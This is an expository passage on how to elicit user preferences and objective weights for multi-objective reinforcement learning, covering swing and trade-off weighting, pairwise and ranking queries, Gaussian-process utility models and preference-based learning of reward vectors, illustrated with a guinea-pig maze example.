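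In the maze with an extra stash of 2 units of carrot, normalisation made a guinea pig with a hay weight of 0.55 give up all the carrot. To prevent this, the carrot weight should double relative to the hay weight, because the carrot range now covers twice as much food. The hay weight then falls to 0.38, and the guinea pig goes to the new stash.

People make only part of this adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that participants adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods tested. They measured this with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their average as 0.34, and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same average. In five of six experiments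 by Beattie and Baron, the range made no difference. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew. Reward functions often have unfamiliar scales too, so users of a learning agent might pay more attention to ranges than car buyers do, but this is a guess.

How the analyst words the question matters a lot. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking in two experiments, and Monat reports the index for each. The questions below use these three ways to ask about the maze with the extra carrot.

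| Method | Question | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weights | How important are hay and carrot? | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | Starting from no food, how much do you value going from 0 to 1 of hay, compared with going from 0 to 2 of carrot? | 0.62 |
| Trade-off weights | How much carrot would be as good as 1 of hay? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

In swing weighting, the user gives 100 points to the most valuable change and rates the others against it. This guinea pig would give the carrot swing 100 and the hay swing 61, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. In the trade-off method, it would give the exchange rate between the two foods, 1.22. Both questions mention specific amounts, so the user is less likely to answer from a general attitude towards hay.

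Fischer explains that the more a task makes people compare values across objectives, the more their weights respond to ranges. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, supports this. It tested the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare the importance of objectives two at a time, and found that the resulting weights were significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing or trade-off weights. Comparing objectives in pairs therefore doesn't help much if the user is still comparing importance in the abstract.

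Even an index of 0.62 can lead to the wrong choice. Monat constructs an example with three cars that differ in price by only $200. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. After rescaling, the cars score as follows:

| Car | Price | Weights not adjusted | Adjusted with an index of 0.62 | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
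| Saturn | $16,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The Accord is the best car on everything except price, and the price difference is trivial. But the Cavalier narrowly wins with the partly adjusted weights. Monat chose the numbers to produce this error and says that under-adjustment often does no harm. It is risky when the options hardly differ on an important objective. In reinforcement learning, this could happen when a user cares a lot about energy but every policy on the front uses nearly the same amount.

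Unlike Fischer, Monat concludes from these experiments that if people have stable ideas of how important each objective is, the analyst should fix the scale. The buyer names a terrible price and an excellent one from experience, such as $6,000 and $4,000 for a television, and these become 0 and 10. Televisions at $5,200 and $5,050 then score 4.0 and 4.75, where ordinary rescaling would give them 0 and 10. For a learning agent, the advantage is that the scale doesn't change when the algorithm finds a more extreme policy. However, the user needs enough experience of each objective to name the endpoints, which is easy for prices but hard for a robot's torso height.

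Swing and trade-off questions are clearly better than asking about importance, but the weights still depend partly on how the analyst asks. In the trade-off method, the analyst has to choose one attribute to trade against the others. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about apartments with three attributes. As they expected, choosing the most important attribute rather than the least important one had a significant effect on the weights. Using both as references reduced the effect. They also review experiments in which swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

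### Choosing from a list

A program could instead show the user each policy's average return on each objective, and perhaps a video or a short description of the policy. Barrett and Narayanan wrote descriptions such as "Go to R1, dodging all Es" for the six policies in their resource grid, and anyone can choose from a list like that.

Longer lists of options are harder to choose from. Removing dominated options shortens the list a lot with two objectives but much less with many, because an option is removed only if another matches or beats it on every objective. If 256 options had independent random scores, about six would remain on average with two objectives, and at least 224 with eleven. Real objectives are often correlated, which lets more options be removed. In a traffic study in Amsterdam, described below, 75 of 256 options remained with eleven objectives. A table with 75 rows and eleven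 columns is still a lot for a person to read, and some decisions involve more objectives. Hayes and colleagues cite work that considers seventeen for buying a tank.

If the user accepts a small loss in utility, Optimistic Linear Support can shorten the list by leaving out policies that are only slightly better than those it keeps. In the team problems described earlier, this shortened the list a lot with two objectives but much less with four, when users most need a shorter list. The loss is guaranteed to be small only for users with linear utility, since the omitted policies could include another user's favourite.

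The display can also mislead. Average returns don't show how much runs differ, which matters to a patient who will have a treatment once. The order of presentation may matter too. Sun and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Buchanan and Corner on production scheduling. The starting point affected the final choice when decision makers moved step by step from a given solution to better ones, but not when they could explore the solutions freely. This is a reason to let users browse a set in any order, although browsing gets tiring as the set grows.

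### Asking for comparisons

A program can shorten the search by asking the user to compare two policies at a time. If the user has linear utility and prefers a policy with value vector A to one with value vector B, then

w·A ≥ w·B, or w·(A − B) ≥ 0.

With two objectives, this cuts the range of possible weights at one point and removes everything on one side. With three, it cuts the triangle of weights along a straight line.

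In the original maze, suppose a guinea pig prefers stash 3 to stash 1. Its hay weight is then at most 0.6, which rules out stash 1. If it also prefers stash 3 to stash 2, the weight is at least 0.4. Stash 3 is the best choice for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so these two answers identify it without determining the exact weight. When policies lie in order along a two-objective hull, each comparison of neighbours can halve the number of candidates, so ten policies need at most four answers.

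Comparisons can also reveal that no weights fit a user's preferences. If utility is linear, a guinea pig that prefers stash 4 to stash 1 has a hay weight below 0.57, and one that prefers stash 4 to stash 3 has a hay weight above 0.67. An animal that gives both answers either made a mistake or has non-linear utility. A program that assumes linear utility has to treat one of the answers as an error. If it only asks about policies on the convex hull, it won't show the animal stash 4 at all.

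Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, handle both mistakes and non-linear utility. They assume only that utility rises with every objective, and they model it with a Gaussian process. For every value vector, this model gives a best guess of the user's utility and a measure of uncertainty, on the assumption that similar vectors have similar utilities. The program then repeats three steps:

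1. It picks a policy that might improve on the best one so far, by weighing how good the policy looks against how uncertain that guess is.
2. It asks the user to compare this policy with others.
3. It updates the model with the answer.

To allow for mistakes, the model adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each utility. The probability that the user picks the policy worth u₁ over the one worth u₂ is then

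Φ((u₁ − u₂) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the utilities differ by σ, the user picks the better policy 76% of the time. A surprising answer therefore makes some utility functions less likely without ruling them out.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users with five objectives, averaging over 100 runs. In one test, they varied the initial assumption about a user's preferences. Starting from equal linear weights helped the method find good options sooner, but keeping that assumption throughout led to worse final options than starting with no assumption. Dropping it after five questions gave better results. Linear weights were, unsurprisingly, a poor final description of these users, whose utility functions were deliberately non-linear.

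The simulations also compared types of question. In the pairwise version, the user compares the current favourite with one new option. In the ranking version, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list, which gives the program more information per option. Ranking generally did best, and pairwise questions did worst, especially when the simulated users made more mistakes.

In the next experiment, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between job offers that differed in salary, days at home and probation period. They had one minute for each type of question. In that time they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering ones, and they reached similar utility with every type. Ranking was the most popular, even though more people felt the program understood them when it asked pairwise questions. However, participants answered on behalf of a fictional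 person whose preferences they had read about. This let the researchers calculate the utility of each choice, but participants didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam had to choose among 75 undominated settings for the traffic lights in a busy area. The eleven objectives covered delays and queues for different directions and road users. The experts stopped when they were satisfied.

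| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Options seen, pairwise | 22 | 20 |
| Options seen, ranking | 8 | 12 |
| Time, pairwise | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time, ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking and called the system useful. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one of them must have chosen two different settings within about ten minutes, depending on the type of question. The two settings may have been almost equally good, or one search may have stopped too early. It is impossible to tell with two people and no measure of their true utility.

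### Asking during training

In the Amsterdam study, the options existed before the questioning began. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) instead asks the user during training, to avoid spending computing time on policies the user would never pick. The program first trains policies at evenly spaced weights without asking anything, because early policies are so far from the front that comparing them could mislead the user. It then shows the user two policies, updates a Gaussian process model of utility, moves the training weights towards the region the user seems to like, and trains again.

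After a few random pairs, the program asks about the two policies with the highest values of

μ + α√(σn / n_π),

where μ and σ are the predicted utility and the variance of that prediction, n is the number of questions so far, and n_π is how many of them involved this policy. The constant α controls how much the program favours policies it knows little about. The user answers one question per round.

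The 2026 conference version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization* reports better results than eight other algorithms on seven simulated robot tasks and the design of a power system. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the method found policies that ran "like a dog". The abstract doesn't say how many people answered questions, so the results are stronger evidence that the search works than that the method suits a range of users.

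In the dog example, a person who watches two robots may prefer the one with the more natural gait, but the model only receives returns such as speed and energy use. If two gaits have the same returns, the model must assign them the same utility. It can reflect a preference for natural gaits only to the extent that their returns differ from those of other gaits.

Another problem is that the Gaussian process utility model can represent a non-linear preference, but the basic version of the method trains each policy on a weighted sum. If a guinea pig wanted stash 4, the model could learn that policies near (0.7, 0.4) are desirable, but training would still produce only stash 1 or stash 3. Li and Guo allow other ways of combining the objectives, which could fix this.

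### Reading weights from behaviour

Sometimes the user has already made the choice, for example by driving a car or routing a delivery. Barrett and Narayanan point out that convex hull value iteration can run in reverse to infer the weights behind such behaviour. The algorithm stores the useful value vectors for every action in every state. For each action the agent takes, an observer can therefore find the weights that make that action best, and keep only the weights consistent with every action seen so far.

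This yields a range of weights, often a wide one. A guinea pig that goes to stash 1 could have any hay weight from 0.6 to 1. Watching it make that choice a hundred times doesn't narrow the range, because every weight in it leads to the same choice. The uncertainty doesn't matter in the original maze, since stash 1 is best throughout the range. But suppose the experimenter adds a stash with reward (0.9, 0.3). The new stash beats stash 1 when the hay weight is below 0.75, so the observer can't predict where the animal will go.

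Seeing what an agent chooses in different situations narrows the range of weights it could have. In the worked backup from earlier, an agent in state X chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in state Y it can also choose (0.6, 0.6). If it takes (1, 0) in X, its weight on the first objective is at least 0.5. If it takes (0.6, 0.6) in Y, the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Together, the two choices put the weight between 0.5 and 0.6. An observer has to wait for such situations to arise, but a program that asks questions can create them.

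The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally and has linear utility. If a guinea pig goes to stash 4, no weights are consistent with its choice. It might be confused, have taken a wrong turn, or want at least 0.7 of hay, and the observation alone isn't enough to tell which. A method that treated each action as noisy evidence, as Zintgraf and colleagues treat answers, would allow for such choices, but it would always return some weights, even for an animal whose preferences no weights can describe.

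### Learning the rewards themselves

The methods described so far are given the reward for each objective and only have to learn how the user combines them. But often nobody has written those rewards down. Preference-based reinforcement learning normally handles this by showing a person pairs of short clips and fitting a single reward to their choices. With several objectives, it has to learn a vector of rewards, one for each.

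Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the teacher two clips and a weight vector w, and ask which clip is better under those weights. If R₀ and R₁ are the learned returns of the two clips, their model says that the teacher prefers clip 1 with probability

exp(w·R₁) / (exp(w·R₀) + exp(w·R₁)).

They adjust the learned rewards until the model predicts the answers well, then train a weight-conditioned policy on those rewards with envelope Q-learning.

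The teacher in the experiments was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. In each round, it judged 300 pairs of clips under 10 weight vectors each, or 3,000 judgements. Over five training runs, the learned rewards gave about the same expected utility as the true ones on Deep Sea Treasure and the fruit tree. They gave lower hypervolume than the true rewards on a resource-gathering task, but higher expected utility on an energy-storage task and a highway task.

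Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guide the agent more flexibly than raw rewards. But the teacher's answers came entirely from those rewards, so they can't have added any information about what a user wants. The gain probably comes from training, because a learned reward may be smoother or better scaled and therefore easier for a neural network to learn from.

A human teacher would also find these questions hard. To say which of two drives is better if speed counts for 70% and comfort for 30%, a person needs to know what a unit of each is worth. People got this judgement wrong in the experiments on ranges. Mu and colleagues prove that much easier questions, in which the teacher judges one objective at a time, are enough to recover the Pareto front, including any dents. For example, the teacher might say which drive was faster and which was more comfortable. But those answers don't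 show how much speed a given amount of comfort is worth, so the weights that someone later puts on the learned rewards have no fixed meaning. The envelope method that trains the policy also can't reach the dents, even though the proof covers them.

*LEMUR* divides the work of giving feedback among several teachers. An operator can tell whether a robot put an object in the right place, while an engineer may be needed to judge wear on the joints. The program learns one reward for each teacher and trains a set of policies that make different trade-offs between those rewards, but someone else must still choose the weights. The main experiments used programs as teachers, on four simulated robot and landing tasks with five runs each. According to the paper, the method still works when some answers are wrong or the number of questions is limited.

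### Letting people say they can't compare

In all of these methods, the user must pick a winner or call a tie. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds the answer "incomparable" for pairs in which each option is better on some objective, such as stash 1 and stash 3. This answer shows where the objectives conflict, and the user can give it without weighing them against each other.

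Their model gives each possible answer a score and makes answers with higher scores more likely. Let δ be the difference between the two options' utility vectors, and d the number of objectives. The scores are

- first option better: half the sum of the entries of δ
- second option better: minus half that sum
- equal: a constant α
- incomparable: γ√d times the standard deviation of the entries of δ, plus a constant β.

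With γ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0, when the difference is (4, 6), the first option scores 5 and "incomparable" scores 1.4. When the difference is (4, −6), "incomparable" scores 7.1 and every other answer scores at most 1.

The answers therefore depend only on the sum of the differences and on their spread. The program can't detect any change to the rewards that preserves both, however many answers it collects. With two objectives, the only such change is to swap them. The program can learn that there are two conflicting goals, but not which is hay and which is carrot, so someone has to label the sliders afterwards. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the rewards fit the answers equally well.

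There is a further ambiguity about how strong the conflict is. A program that overestimates γ, the user's sensitivity to conflict, will learn rewards that conflict too little. Let c be the true γ divided by the assumed one. With two objectives, a weight vector w on the learned rewards acts like

(½, ½) + c(w − (½, ½))

on the true ones, apart from a possible swap. If c = 0.5, moving a slider from 0 to 1 only covers true hay weights from 0.25 to 0.75, which in the maze still reaches all three useful stashes. If c = 0.1, it covers 0.45 to 0.55, and the user always gets stash 3.

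Drago and colleagues work out when policies trained on the learned rewards are still Pareto-optimal for the true ones, assuming linear scalarisation and enough data to match the user's answers exactly:

| Objectives | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 | Policies that are best for some weights on the learned rewards are also best for some weights on the true ones |
| 3 | Pareto-optimal for weights near equal, and approximately so for the rest |
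| 4 or more | Pareto-optimal for weights near equal, with no guarantee for the rest |

For three objectives, the approximation means that no other policy can beat the chosen one on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest objective's range. "Near equal" means within 1/(d − 1) of the distance from equal weights to a corner of the weight space, which is half the distance with three objectives and a quarter with five. The guarantee always holds for equal weights. Even where it holds, the policies may cover only part of the front, as the example with c = 0.1 shows.

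This paper is theoretical, with an illustration on a small grid and no human users. People may not use "incomparable" as the model assumes. Someone might press the button because the clips are confusing, a possibility Drago and colleagues set aside. The results are still useful as a warning, because they show that even unlimited answers of this kind may not identify the objectives. Asking about one named objective at a time avoids the rotation problem but takes more questions.

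### Searching along the front

In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, a short paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, Liu, Kong and Zhang use a language model to write several simple reward functions, then fit only the weights between them, not the objectives themselves, to preference data. With five rewards, this leaves four free numbers to learn, and a person can read the result.

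When the weights change, the method adjusts the existing policy instead of training a new one. It adds a second term to the usual training step. This term points along the Pareto front from the current policy and is meant to move the policy from one good trade-off to the next without leaving the front. Liu and colleagues describe this direction as safe for every objective. That can't be literally true for a policy already on the front, where any move that raises one objective must lower another. They may mean only that the step avoids unnecessary losses.

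The experiments covered four simulated robot tasks, such as unlocking a door, with five runs each. The method nearly matched expert-designed rewards on two tasks and beat them on a third. But the experiments measured how often the robot completed the task, and the paper doesn't say who supplied the preferences. A robot can open a cabinet every time and still move faster or more roughly than its owner would like. The results therefore support the claim about efficient training more than the claim about matching preferences.

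### Does a set only postpone the choice?

One objection to computing a set of policies is that it leaves the harder problem, choosing among them, unsolved. Li and Guo make a version of this objection, arguing that users normally deploy one policy or a few, and that a large set adds work and irrelevant information. Hayes and colleagues reply that people who see the outcomes can make an informed decision, whereas people who set weights beforehand have to guess what the weights will do.

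The objection is right that a set contains no information about the user. If a committee disagrees about how much a view is worth, it will still disagree after reading the list. But the members will know which trade-offs are available, which they could not have learned by thinking about weights. They might find that a small detour saves most of the view, in which case the disagreement hardly matters, or that no affordable route does.

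Indirect evidence suggests that people judge outcomes better than coefficients. Fischer's participants responded to ranges far more when the question mentioned specific changes. The specialists who tuned eight weights for the lunar lander mostly failed without help, even though they had a clear target. However, the Amsterdam experts show that choices between outcomes can be unstable too. None of these studies compared the satisfaction of users given sliders with that of users given a list of outcomes for the same trained policies. That experiment would be fairly cheap and would directly test Hayes and colleagues' reply.

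Good questions about the set can make a long list easier to choose from without giving up the set. The Amsterdam experts looked at between 8 and 22 of the 75 settings before they were satisfied. If one of them later regrets the choice, the other settings are still available. A program that trains only towards the answers it received may have to train again.
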